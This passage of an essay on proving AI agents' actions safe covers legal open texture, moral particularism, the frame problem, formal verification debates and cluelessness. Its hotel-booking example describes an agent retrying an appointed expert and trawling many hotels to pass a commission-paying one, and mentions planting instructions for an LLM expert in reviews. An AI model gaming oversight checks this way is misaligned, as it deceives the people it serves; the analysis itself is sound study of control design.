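- V3. A wheelchair is not a vehicle, with or without a motor.

Helicopters are now out and wheelchairs are in. But V2 also bans a child's battery-powered toy car, and V3 does not help someone on a mobility scooter. The barrier also stays down for an ambulance, so the keepers write another exception:

- V4. An ambulance may enter when it is answering a call.

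A doctor then arrives in her own car to help a jogger who has collapsed. Each clause of the rule gives the right answer in the case that prompted it, but nobody wrote any of them with the doctor in mind.

Real rule-makers go through the same process. The US National Park Service's *General Provisions; Electric Bicycles* (2020) dealt with a machine that resembles both a bicycle and a motor vehicle. The regulation defines electric bicycles, excludes them from the definition of a motor vehicle and lets park superintendents allow them where ordinary bicycles may go. The agency's later proposal, *Powered Micromobility Devices*, would create another category for electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways.

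Hart's own example probably came from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), according to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). The Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane counted as a vehicle under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. The law's definition covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which seems to include an aeroplane. The Court nevertheless decided that "vehicle" here brought to mind something moving on land, and Congress later added aircraft to the law.

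The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. He asked how Hart's rule against vehicles in the park would apply to a group of patriots who wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule, even in a seemingly clear case, without knowing what the rule is for.

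A designer could try to write the purpose into the definition by banning whatever endangers visitors or disturbs their peace, but "endangers" and "disturbs" have more open texture than "vehicle". The designer could also accept the odd result. Schauer reads the dispute as partly about how formal a legal system should be, and a gate that requires proof is about as formal as a system can be. Designers of some legal systems may prefer to lose an occasional memorial if that gives them rules that officials cannot bend.

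Adding clauses works fairly well for vehicles, because people rarely invent new kinds. Even so, Luu's *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* describes a simple online game by David Turner in which players receive the park rule and instructions for interpreting it, and still disagree about which cases break it. Adding clauses works much less well for words like "suitable". A hotel with a steep staircase and a lively bar might delight one family and ruin another's holiday, so almost every use of the word is a new case, and a list of exceptions would never be complete.

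### Whether anyone could write down what is right

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that no set of rules could capture morally right action. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone drafts a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong even to her, though she has not changed her mind.

He thought people resist this because they assume that anyone who acts consistently must be following a rule that could in principle be stated. He used an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's to attack the assumption. A pupil who has learned to keep adding 2 gets to 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing that he is going on as before. Further instructions may not help, since he could misunderstand those too. If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, a kind person's consistency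 does not need a formula behind it either.

The example of adding 2 fits McDowell's argument poorly, because programmers can easily write a rule for it. His argument removes one reason to expect a complete moral code, but it does not prove that none exists.

Jonathan Dancy, who defends a view called *particularism*, holds that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one setting and against it, or not at all, in another. If Ann has borrowed a book from Ben, that is normally a reason to give it back to him. But if she finds out that Ben stole it from a library, having borrowed it from him may be no reason to return it to him. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but the pleasure a crowd would take in a public hanging seems to count against holding one.

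This would defeat a simple kind of moral code, which gives every feature of an act a fixed weight and approves the act when the total is positive:

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ > 0

Each *f* is 1 if the act has the feature and 0 if it does not. If pleasure counts in favor of a picnic and against a hanging, no single weight for pleasure is right in both cases.

Generalists, who believe that morality rests on principles, have several replies. Roger Crisp argues that examples like Ann's describe the reason incompletely. On his view, the full reason is that the act returns property to its rightful owner, which counts the same way in both versions of the story. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons change with the setting but deny that this rules out principles, because a principle can include the change. For example, "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's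 suffering" is still a general principle. The formula can represent it by adding a term such as w₁₂f₁f₂, which takes effect only when both features are present.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue from how people learn moral words. Children hear "right" and "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts, then use the words for new ones in ways that others understand. This would be very surprising if the right acts had no pattern in common.

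Simple counting supports McKeever and Ridge. A fixed list of 30 yes-or-no predicates has about a billion combinations, and a designer could in principle write a verdict beside each. The resulting table would be a complete code, unless two acts with the same combination deserved different verdicts. Particularists therefore have to claim that no finite vocabulary would separate all the right acts from the wrong ones, and examples of reasons that favor one act and count against another do not establish that.

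But a gate needs a code that somebody has written down, and the generalists have argued only that a code may exist. The pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer could be one that people recognize but can't state, like the sound of a patient getting worse. W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed basic duties such as keeping promises and not harming others, thought that no general rule settles which duty takes priority when they conflict. A gate with his list in its rule base could prove that there is a moral reason for an act, but not that the act is right.

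### Choosing a code and having it obeyed

Bringsjord and colleagues propose that the overseers choose an ethical code and make the robots obey it. They express no preference between ethical theories and would let a hospital combine them, using a utilitarian code for doses of painkiller and a code of strict duties for mercy killing. The chosen code would classify each medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. A proof can then establish that the robot has obeyed the code, even if no code captures all of morality.

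This is a sensible answer for a household that wants its bills paid within limits. It also makes behaviour easier to predict, which makes it easier for people to trust whoever is acting. Brad Hooker has claimed this advantage for moral principles in general.

In Bringsjord and colleagues' intensive care example, one of the candidate codes, a harsh utilitarian one, obliges the first robot to switch off its patient's life support for the sake of the transplants. If the overseers installed that code, the robot could give a valid proof that it ought to end her life. The overseers avoid the code only because it does not guarantee the best outcome, according to a ranking that Bringsjord and colleagues chose themselves and entered as premises. An overseer who preferred five transplants to one life could enter the opposite ranking, and the prover would derive conclusions from it in the same way.

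The robot therefore proves only that its action conforms to the code. To prove that the action is beneficial, it would also need the premise that whatever the code allows or requires is beneficial. The overseers' choice of the code does not make that premise true.

### Appointing an expert

A designer who cannot define "suitable" can appoint someone to decide what is suitable. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) includes this option in a gate for agents that may be working for someone else. Two parties sign a formal contract, and before each tool call the agent has to prove that the call will comply with it. Where a clause requires a judgement that no formula gives, the parties name an *appointed expert*, and the agent may treat the expert's verdict as true in its proof. The expert can be a language model with a fixed prompt, a vision model or a human reviewer.

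In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. Both parties agree at signing on a model and a prompt that will rate hotels out of ten from photos and reviews. The contract then needs only a simple clause about hotels:

for every booked hotel h, rating(h) ≥ 7

Here rating(h) is the expert's recorded answer. The agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The gate blocks the booking because no qualifying rating is on record, so it does not have to detect the agency's motive. The agent asks the expert, which gives Belvedere a 5. It asks again to try to get a higher rating, but the system returns the recorded 5. It then tries Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8. The hotel clause now requires only a proof that 8 is at least 7, and since the price also fits the budget, the booking goes through.

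The record matters because a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose a poor hotel has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 7 or more each time the agent asks. If the answers were independent, ten requests would produce at least one passing score with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A stable record also protects bookings the agent has already made. The clause has to hold throughout the contract, so if a second opinion lowered Aurora from an 8 to a 6, an existing booking there would breach the contract, even though the hotel was acceptable the day before.

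The model also returns a number when the agent proposes something the parties never considered, such as a treehouse or a canal boat. The parties don't have to decide in advance whether a treehouse could be suitable, and neither can change the meaning of "suitable" during a dispute.

### Pleasing the expert

Hotels choose their own photos and write their own descriptions. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, a hotel could write its description to win a good rating without being a good hotel. If the expert is a language model, someone could also plant instructions for it in a review. The system reuses a rating for the same hotel and the same evidence, but an agency that controls the evidence could submit new photos to get another rating. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the contract should specify what the expert sees, limit repeated attempts and state when new evidence justifies another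 rating.

Those precautions do not stop an agent from choosing among many hotels. Suppose the agency has 30 unsuitable partner hotels, and the expert wrongly passes 5% of unsuitable hotels. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one partner passes is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

The agent can then book that hotel with a valid proof, having asked about each hotel only once and submitted honest evidence every time.

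Borderline cases are another weakness, because the judgement that separates a 6 from a 7 may be less precise than the cutoff. In the *TASTE* experiments, the order of two research proposals could affect a model's judgement. Fixing the prompt would also fix the order, which would make the answer repeatable but no more accurate.

The parties also choose the expert before they know what will happen. If one of the children breaks a leg after the parties sign, the family will start to care a lot about stairs, but the expert will still rate hotels by the old prompt. Rewriting the prompt would deal with the problem of the stairs, much as V4 dealt with the ambulance.

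### Final, but not infallible

Even an honest expert with good evidence leaves a step unproved. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish the claim that the records describe the world correctly from *adequacy*, the claim that a world matching those records and clauses has the protection the parties want. A correct record can establish that this model, with this prompt and these photos, gave Aurora an 8. If the parties want only hotels that the expert has rated 7 or higher, adequacy follows immediately. If they want hotels that suit the family, the proof needs another premise:

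rating(h) ≥ 7 ⇒ suitable(h)

This premise assumes that the expert's judgement is right, which nothing in the contract proves. Ciliberto and colleagues propose testing candidate experts on borderline and adversarial examples before signing. They leave for future evaluation whether such measures work and whether an expert captures the judgement the parties intended.

Hart's later book *The Concept of Law* (1961) draws a comparison with games that have an official scorer. The players must accept the scorer's rulings as final, but there is still a scoring rule, and the scorer can apply it wrongly. If the score were whatever the scorer announced, it would be a different game. In the same way, the family can agree to be bound by Aurora's 8, but their agreement doesn't change how quiet the rooms are.

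Appointing an expert therefore closes the gap for the claim that the agent kept to the contract, but the claim that the booking is good for the family still depends on the premise that the expert's ratings are reliable. This is still useful, because the parties can see that premise before they sign and can test it by asking earlier guests whether the highly rated hotels suited them. But such a test would only produce a track record, which would have the same weaknesses as any other track record.

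The clinic's rule base already treats the clinician as an appointed expert, since it allows the assistant to move an appointment when a clinician orders the change. The assistant could send the patient's file to the duty nurse and ask whether her condition warrants an early visit. If the nurse orders one, the assistant can prove that the rules allow the move without anyone having to define "warrants". A model with a fixed prompt could answer sooner and at any hour, but it would judge only the evidence the clinic had agreed to give it, while the nurse could call the patient and ask about something that isn't in the file.

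## Facts about the world that no axiom states

Even when every term has a definition, a proof about an action needs facts about the world, and people rely on many facts they have never thought to write down. For example, moving one patient's appointment does not cancel anybody else's, and someone who loses her lift may not turn up. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in the late 1950s that programs could reason from common knowledge of this kind if someone wrote it out as logical sentences. Researchers who tried found that describing even simple actions took far more sentences than they had expected.

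### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem* in 1969. Suppose a room has a door and a light. At time 0 the door is closed and the light is off, and then a robot opens the door. With ¬ for "not", a designer might write:

- ¬open(0)
- ¬lit(0)
- open(1)

These axioms allow the light to be off at time 1, but they also allow it to have come on, so they can't prove that it is still off. Adding a *frame axiom*, lit(1) ⇔ lit(0), makes the proof possible. But if there are 100 actions and 1,000 conditions, and each action changes ten conditions, the designer needs 99,000 frame axioms to state what each action leaves unchanged.

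Raymond Reiter found a shorter way in 1991, which is to write one axiom for each condition and list everything that can change it:

open(t+1) ⇔ opens(t) ∨ (open(t) ∧ ¬closes(t))

The door is open at the next moment exactly when the robot opens it now, or it is already open and the robot does not close it. This cuts the 99,000 axioms to 1,000. But each axiom is now true only if it lists everything that can change the fact it describes. If the wind can blow the door shut, the door axiom is false, and a gate that relies on it will accept proofs of false conclusions.

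Inside a computer, a designer can often make the list complete, because only certain instructions can change a given piece of memory. *Separation logic*, a method for proving things about programs, takes advantage of this. If a piece of code *C* turns a situation *P* into *Q*, and *R* describes a separate part of memory that *C* does not touch, then *R* is still true afterwards:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

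Companies have used tools based on this rule to check codebases of tens of millions of lines. The clinic's gate could likewise prove that moving one appointment leaves every other booking in the database unchanged. But it could not prove that the move won't affect the rest of the patient's week, because the database does not record her other commitments.

### Preconditions and side effects

McCarthy illustrated the *qualification problem* with a rowboat. A first attempt at a rule for crossing a river might be:

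rows ∧ oars ∧ rowlocks ⇒ across

The oars and rowlocks also have to be unbroken and fit each other. The hull must be sound, the river must not be in flood, and the boat must not be chained to the bank. However long the list becomes, anyone can think of another requirement. If the gate's designer leaves the hull out of the rule, the gate will accept a proof that a leaking boat will get across. But if the designer includes the hull and everything else, the agent has to prove each item before it may row, and it will rarely be able to.

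The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. Suppose there is a bag in the boat, and the rule base contains the sensible law that things in a boat go where the boat goes:

in(bag, boat) ∧ at(boat, x) ⇒ at(bag, x)

If the designer has also written a frame axiom saying that rowing does not move bags, that axiom and the law about boats together imply that the bag is on both banks at once. If the rule base also includes an axiom that nothing is in two places, it contradicts itself, so the gate could find a proof for any action. The designer can drop the frame axiom and keep the law about boats, which implies that the bag moves, but only after noticing that rowing has this effect. In a large rule base, people may not notice such a contradiction until an agent's proof uses it.

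### Assuming that nothing odd has happened

People cross rivers without checking an endless list. They assume that the boat is sound unless they see a reason to think otherwise. In 1980 McCarthy and Reiter each published a formal version of this habit, now called *default reasoning*. The rule for the rowboat gets one extra condition:

rows ∧ oars ∧ rowlocks ∧ ¬abnormal ⇒ across

McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. Reiter's method permits a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else known. Under either method, a report of a hole in the hull cancels the conclusion that the boat will get across, which could not happen in a deductive proof.

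Defaults also deal with much of the frame problem, since a designer can write a single default that things stay as they are. But to accept a default step, the verifier must search all the records to establish that nothing contradicts it, which is harder than checking only the lines of the proof. A program can do this for a finite set of records and simple rules. In more expressive languages, no general procedure can determine whether an assumption is consistent with everything else.

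An agent that relies on a default also treats a lack of reports as evidence. If nobody has reported a hole, it concludes that there is no hole. The default "a firm is honest unless the records suggest otherwise" would let the household's bill-paying agent pay Dunmore for the burst pipe, but it would also let the agent pay a new swindler whose records show nothing suspicious yet.

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale found a more surprising difficulty in the mid-1980s. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred, whom later writers identify as a turkey:

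- alive(0) and ¬loaded(0)
- loaded(1)
- loaded(2) ⇒ ¬alive(3)

Nothing in the axioms mentions what happens to the gun during the wait, so a default has to fill this in. If the default is that as little as possible changes, there are two answers:

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected: gun loaded? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected: Fred alive? | yes | yes | yes | no |
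| Unwanted: gun loaded? | no | yes | no | no |
| Unwanted: Fred alive? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the expected answer, the gun becomes loaded and Fred dies, while in the unwanted one, the gun becomes loaded and then unloads for no reason. Each has two changes, so the default does not favour either. The bag in the boat can cause the same problem, because a bag that falls out as the boat leaves involves no more changes than a bag that crosses the river.

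A gate needs a rule for cases where its defaults give two answers. If it accepts a conclusion that holds in either answer, an agent that wants to fire the gun can submit a proof that Fred will survive. If it accepts only conclusions that hold in both, it will reject that proof, but it will also reject proofs about many harmless actions for which somebody can construct a strange alternative.

Logicians had solved the Yale problem by the end of the 1980s. Reiter's kind of axiom, for example, solves it by specifying that a loaded gun stays loaded unless someone unloads or fires it. This solution again depends on a complete list of causes. If a bystander might have removed the bullets during the wait, the unwanted answer describes something that could happen.

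### Attempts to write everything down

Hayes argued in the late 1970s that researchers were spending too long on toy examples. In *The Naive Physics Manifesto* he proposed formalizing a large part of what ordinary people know about the physical world. He began with liquids, which are difficult because they have no shape of their own and do not stay in one piece. When someone pours tea from a pot into two cups, it is hard to say which object has gone where. Hayes described such events with "histories", pieces of space and time with natural boundaries, such as the inside of a cup from the moment of pouring until someone drinks the tea.

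McCarthy thought this was the wrong approach. His *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) object that building everything on regions of space and time encumbers most everyday reasoning. In everyday situations, he wrote, there is no clear boundary between the thing of interest and the rest of the world. People also lack measurements, a precise theory and the ability to do the calculations. Physics helps only in places. Someone who drops a barometer from a roof and times its fall at three seconds can work out the height of the building:

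h = ½gt² ≈ ½ × 9.8 × 3² ≈ 44 metres

But common sense has to choose that formula and decide when to stop the watch.

Later researchers tried formalizing smaller pieces. Ernest Davis set them the problem of a cook who cracks an egg into a bowl, with variations such as a bowl made of paper. Published solutions used dozens of axioms, and a new variation could require more.

The largest attempt by far is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 and worked on until his death in 2023. His team entered facts, for example that nobody can be in two places at once and that people who die stay dead. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and assertions, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work.

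The team could not keep so many statements consistent, so they divided them into thousands of internally consistent "microtheories". Dracula can be a vampire in the microtheory for a novel, while the one for the real world has no vampires. Cyc had practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for instance, used it to help researchers find patients who met the conditions for a study. It could also match a request for pictures of happy people to the caption "a man watching his daughter learn to walk". But Lenat had hoped Cyc would eventually learn most of what it needed by reading, and decades later people were still entering much of its knowledge by hand.

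A hundredfold error in the estimate suggests that a designer who expects to finish the list of common facts will probably misjudge its length, though it does not prove that the task is endless.

Medicine offered a narrower field, with rules that doctors already used. In 1989 a group meeting at Arden Homestead in New York State began work on Arden Syntax, a formal language that would let hospitals share such rules. Each module covers a single decision, such as warning a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with an allergy. The logic is the same everywhere, but hospitals stored their data under different names and in different ways. The standard therefore put each reference to patient data in curly braces and left the contents to the hospital:

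allergy := read last {the hospital's own query}

A hospital that received a module had to rewrite everything in the braces, a difficulty known as the "curly braces problem". A common format for health records can remove much of this work. But even with a perfect common format, the query will find the allergy only if somebody has recorded it.

### Whether interesting inferences are deductions

McDermott had spent years working on logical approaches to AI before he turned against them in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), complaining that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". In one of his examples, a person who sees an empty soda cup can guess how it came to be empty, but no single explanation follows logically from its being empty.

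A draft reply in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), argues that McDermott asked the wrong question and should have asked which inferences people can usefully turn into deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry may see by intuition that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but geometry lets a program deduce it. Likewise, it became possible to deduce that a program tests for prime numbers only after logicians had given the programming language an exact meaning. According to the draft, each such advance took "many years of foundational studies", and common-sense physics would too.

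The reply is convincing about geometry and programs, and it supports the idea that many gaps in a gate's rule base can be closed, though perhaps slowly. But in his own *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, McCarthy concedes a limit. Within a model of a situation, he wrote, one can do something very like proving that a plan will work, but deciding that the model matches the world well enough also takes other kinds of reasoning. A gate that accepts only deductions cannot make that decision, so somebody has to make it beforehand and enter the result as a premise.

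Doyle (1987) offered a third view in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, though he largely agreed with McDermott. He treats reasoning as an activity in which choosing a worthwhile conclusion depends on what the reasoner wants, since any set of beliefs implies endless useless ones. This matters more for an agent than for its gate, which only has to check the proof the agent finds. But Doyle's account of defaults, which he describes as preferences for making particular assumptions, applies directly to the gate. Whoever adds "the boat is sound unless someone reports a hole" to a rule base has decided that needless trips to inspect boats are worse than an occasional sinking.

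### Cheaper formalization

The groundwork that McCarthy's side expected to take years now takes much less time in some subjects. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project, with several years of funding, to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude completed the project in eleven days in 2026 and produced about fourteen million lines of verified code. *FormalScience* (2026) describes how one physicist used language models to formalize 200 physics statements and their proofs within a month for about $50.

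These projects had existing proofs or derivations to work from. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, find that AI is better at writing proofs than at choosing definitions. A proof checker immediately rejects a faulty proof, but it cannot tell whether a definition captures what a physicist meant. Their small example defines a particle by its speed *v* and a mass *m* greater than zero, and its kinetic energy by

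E = ½mv²

Lean can prove that E is never negative, but not that this is the right definition for the particle someone has in mind or that the formula applies to it. The definition leaves out charge and spin, for instance, and covers only particles moving much slower than light.

Krippendorf and colleagues describe ways to gain confidence in a definition, such as proving that it gives the expected result in known special cases. They also recommend stating a physical assumption as a condition of the theorem that uses it. Adding the assumption as an axiom instead makes every later result depend on it, and two incompatible axioms can undermine all of those results. A gate's designer could likewise require a proof to list its assumptions about the world, so that a person can see what the agent is relying on.

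Formalization can also uncover mistakes in accepted work. One project found that a condition from a widely cited 2006 physics paper missed some edge cases. So formalizing an argument can be worthwhile even when the proof covers only part of the question.

### Biology and the physical world

The argument between McDermott and McCarthy has resurfaced in a dispute over proposals for provably safe AI. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He compares the proposals with what engineers can prove today. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that certain flaws in the code would not make its landing software fail, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and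 one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

Dickson is especially doubtful about proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022, a leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A complete model of a human body would also need data about that particular body. In 2024, researchers published a 1.4-petabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would need more than a million petabytes.

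Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that biologists do not know what much of human RNA does, and that requiring a proof that DNA is safe for humans amounts to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He adds that even with a proof about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality well enough. He would prefer people to spend that effort listing the dangers and examining each one directly.

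Omohundro replied that critics had misread the proposal, and that he and Tegmark were not claiming formal methods could find the rules for every safety property. For DNA synthesis, he had in mind a machine that provably makes only sequences from an approved list drawn up by a biosafety board. He also argued that AI was quickly making attacks on infrastructure more dangerous and proofs much easier to produce. "Coarse protective measures" might have to come before anyone could build better systems.

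A list of approved sequences avoids most of Dickson's objection, and designers could start with machines that are dangerous enough to justify crude rules. But the machine proves only that a sequence is on the list. The board acts as an appointed expert, and the machine will reject a harmless new vaccine until the board approves it. This could block much of the most useful work of an agent doing medical research.

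Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends more ambitious models by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model that puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact temperature. A model can also omit irrelevant detail. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned in a simulation that treated the soft rubber on its bat as three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat many human players. If readings from the real machine differ from the model, a monitor can switch the machine to a more cautious program.

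One critic who had attended the workshop where the guaranteed-safe proposal took shape replied that useful bounds of this kind are not feasible, and that someone who really had a guarantee would not need a monitor. Whether useful bounds are feasible depends on the subject. Engineers already have good upper limits for the temperature of many machines. For a new drug in a patient's body, a safe upper limit on the harm may be death, which is accurate but does not help anyone decide whether to give her the drug. The claim about monitors is too strong, since a proof can be correct while one of its assumptions is false, and a monitor may detect this.

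The evidence since 2024 favours Omohundro on how fast proving would improve, but it does not resolve Dickson's point about biology. Ammann's programme at ARIA dropped a planned call for projects to apply its methods to physical systems, although some existing projects continued. The programme will therefore produce less evidence about whether models of such systems work, but it gave the speed of AI progress as its reason, so the change does not show that these models are impossible.

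### General laws and particular facts

Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in everyday life. Others replied that calculating exactly how water freezes from those laws still requires approximations that draw on experiments. Even a complete set of laws would leave out another kind of premise.

A simple example is a weight on a spring that slides without friction. Omohundro pointed out that one can prove things about such a system without simulating it, because its total energy *E* stays constant. If *k* is the stiffness of the spring, the weight can never be further from its resting point than

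√(2E / k)

If a weight on a spring has at most 1 joule of energy and the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its rest position forever. The law behind this is general, so a designer can add it to a rule base once for every spring. But somebody has to measure the energy and stiffness for this particular spring. The proof also assumes that nobody will kick the weight.

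Decisions about medicine and household bills also depend on both general rules and particular facts. "Do not give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it" is a general rule, and applying it requires a particular fact, such as "This patient is allergic to penicillin." A designer could add her allergy as an axiom, but only after someone had observed it. Better laws sometimes reduce the number of observations an agent needs, as the spring example shows, but some observation is still necessary. A gate therefore needs a way to receive facts while it is running and to decide which of them to accept.

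### Signed records and sensors

A *digital signature* is the usual way to show where a record came from. A laboratory uses a secret key to compute a signature from a test result, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check that the signature matches the result. If someone later changes a single digit of the result, the check fails. A gate can use this check as a step in a proof, provided that the laboratory has kept the first key secret and nobody can forge a signature without it. The result should also include a date, because the signature on an old result remains valid.

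An *attestation* extends this to a device. A temperature sensor in a vaccine fridge can keep its key in a tamper-resistant chip and sign each reading along with a fingerprint of the software it runs. The gate can then reject readings from unknown sensors or altered software. Omohundro and others want hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering. This partly addresses another of Dickson's objections, that a user cannot tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of her or a different one. Ammann's plan for the ARIA programme treats this as an open problem too.

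All of this establishes only that a certain sensor reported 4°C. The vaccines could be at a different temperature, since someone may have put the sensor in iced water. Cameras that sign their photographs have the same weakness, because a camera can take a genuine photograph of a fake picture on a screen. The signing can also go wrong. In 2025 Nikon suspended its photo authentication service and revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image from elsewhere.

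To get from the report to the fact, the proof needs a further premise that the source is reliable on the subject:

says(source, fact) ∧ reliable(source, fact) ⇒ fact

A calibration certificate can support that premise, but the certificate is another signed report, as is any record of the instrument used for the calibration. At some point the designer has to rely on a source's track record. In the refused bill payment, even a perfect signature on the file would have shown only who sent the account number.

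Signatures work much better when making a statement creates the fact. If a user signs "I confirm this payment", the signature is the confirmation, so it makes no sense to ask whether the confirmation is true. This is why Appel and Felten's example works well. Alice's signed request to read a file is itself the request, and Bob can decide whose requests to accept, but he can't make a fridge cold by deciding to trust its thermometer.

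### The clinic's voicemail

The patient mentions in her voicemail that the friend who drives her will be away the week of her appointment. The clinic's phone system could sign the recording with the time and the caller's number, and a language model could transcribe it. If the patient had said "please move my appointment", the recording would be nearly all the proof the gate requires, because its rules already let the assistant act on a patient's request. The clinic would only have to check that the caller was the patient and that the transcript was correct.

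But she did not ask for anything or say that she would be unable to come. A receptionist would suspect that she couldn't, because people who depend on a lift often miss appointments when they lose it. A designer could add this as a default, but patients also normally keep their appointments or ring to cancel, and adding that as a second default would lead to the opposite conclusion. With both defaults in the rule base, the gate has two conflicting answers, as it did for Fred. The designer could give the first default priority when the assistant would only be ringing the patient, since an unnecessary call does little harm.

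Moving the appointment to tomorrow requires more knowledge. The clinic may have booked a blood test for the week before the original visit so that the doctor would have the results. The doctor would then lack them at the earlier appointment, an indirect effect of the move. A rule can catch this if the database links tests to appointments.

The assistant can't learn from the voicemail whether the friend is free tomorrow, or deduce it from any law about patients, friends or cars. If the assistant moves the appointment without asking, the patient may get an earlier slot but have no way to get there.

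## Consequences with no fixed end

Suppose the friend can drive the patient in tomorrow after all. The early visit will still have effects that nobody at the clinic can trace. Her doctor may change her tablets, someone who rings in the morning will find the slot gone, and another patient will take her original appointment six weeks later. A proof that moving her appointment is beneficial would have to cover all the later effects of these changes, or include a premise about where to stop counting them.

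### A proof nobody could finish

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can prove that an action is a duty, by which he meant the possible action that will produce the most value in total. According to his chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a proof would require knowing every circumstance that will combine with the action, every event it will affect "throughout an infinite future", and the value of all those effects, separately and together. It would also require knowing all this about every alternative.

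Moore thought ethics might manage the humbler task of comparing the few alternatives that people are likely to consider. But even this requires assuming that later effects will not usually reverse the result, since people who weigh consequences look ahead only by days or years, or at most a few centuries.

Moore suggested that this might be true because an action's effects spread out over time and mix with causes that would have operated anyway, so in most cases "it will be all the same a hundred years hence". He did not claim to have proved it, and he held that without such a proof, no one has rational grounds for calling one of two actions even probably right.

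### Effects that cancel and reasons that conflict

James Lenman revived the problem in 2000 as an objection to *consequentialism*, the view that an action is right or wrong only because of its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarizes his argument. An action that affects which people come to exist has vast and untraceable consequences. Many of the most important actions do this directly, and a great many trivial ones do it indirectly. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

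*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The help slightly changes where both people are for the rest of the day, so they delay or speed up others by a few seconds. That can change which child a couple conceives, and everything the child does, good or bad, is then partly a result of the help. This counts against Moore's suggestion, because the number of people affected grows with each generation.

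The unforeseeable effects will not neatly cancel out either. Suppose that helping has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. Together, the unforeseeable effects will typically add or subtract about 80 units, so helping has only a 50.4% chance of turning out better than walking on.

Its *expected value*, the probability-weighted average of the possible results, is still exactly 1 unit higher, because each unforeseeable effect adds zero on average. Greaves concludes that such effects give no reason to change a decision. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking on could just as plausibly do so. A gate could use this as a premise and accept a proof about expected value, but not one about the actual outcome.

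Lenman rejects the premise because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, which treats possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. Without restrictions, the principle gives contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, the probability that it is red is 1/2 when the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 when the options are ten colours including red. A gate with the unrestricted principle in its rule base could prove both probabilities, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

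Greaves accepts that the principle needs restrictions and that nobody yet knows how to state them in general. But medical statistics rely on similar reasoning, so someone who rejected all of it would have no grounds for believing a doctor's estimate of their chance of being ill. A designer could perhaps add a narrow rule for stories that match exactly except for which action comes first.

No such rule helps when there are real reasons on both sides. Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. The usual calculation counts the young children whose lives the nets save, but saving them also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this does further good and that it does harm. Governments may also provide less health care when outsiders pay for it. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments do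 not mirror each other, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this *complex* cluelessness, as opposed to the *simple* kind.

Some Bayesians use sets of probability assignments, which can represent this uncertainty, but choosing an action also requires a decision rule. Under a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every assignment, so both donating and keeping the money would be permissible. Under a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any assignment, so neither choice would be permissible. A gate that requires proof of benefit on every reasonable assignment applies the restrictive rule, and it would block inaction too if inaction also needed a proof.

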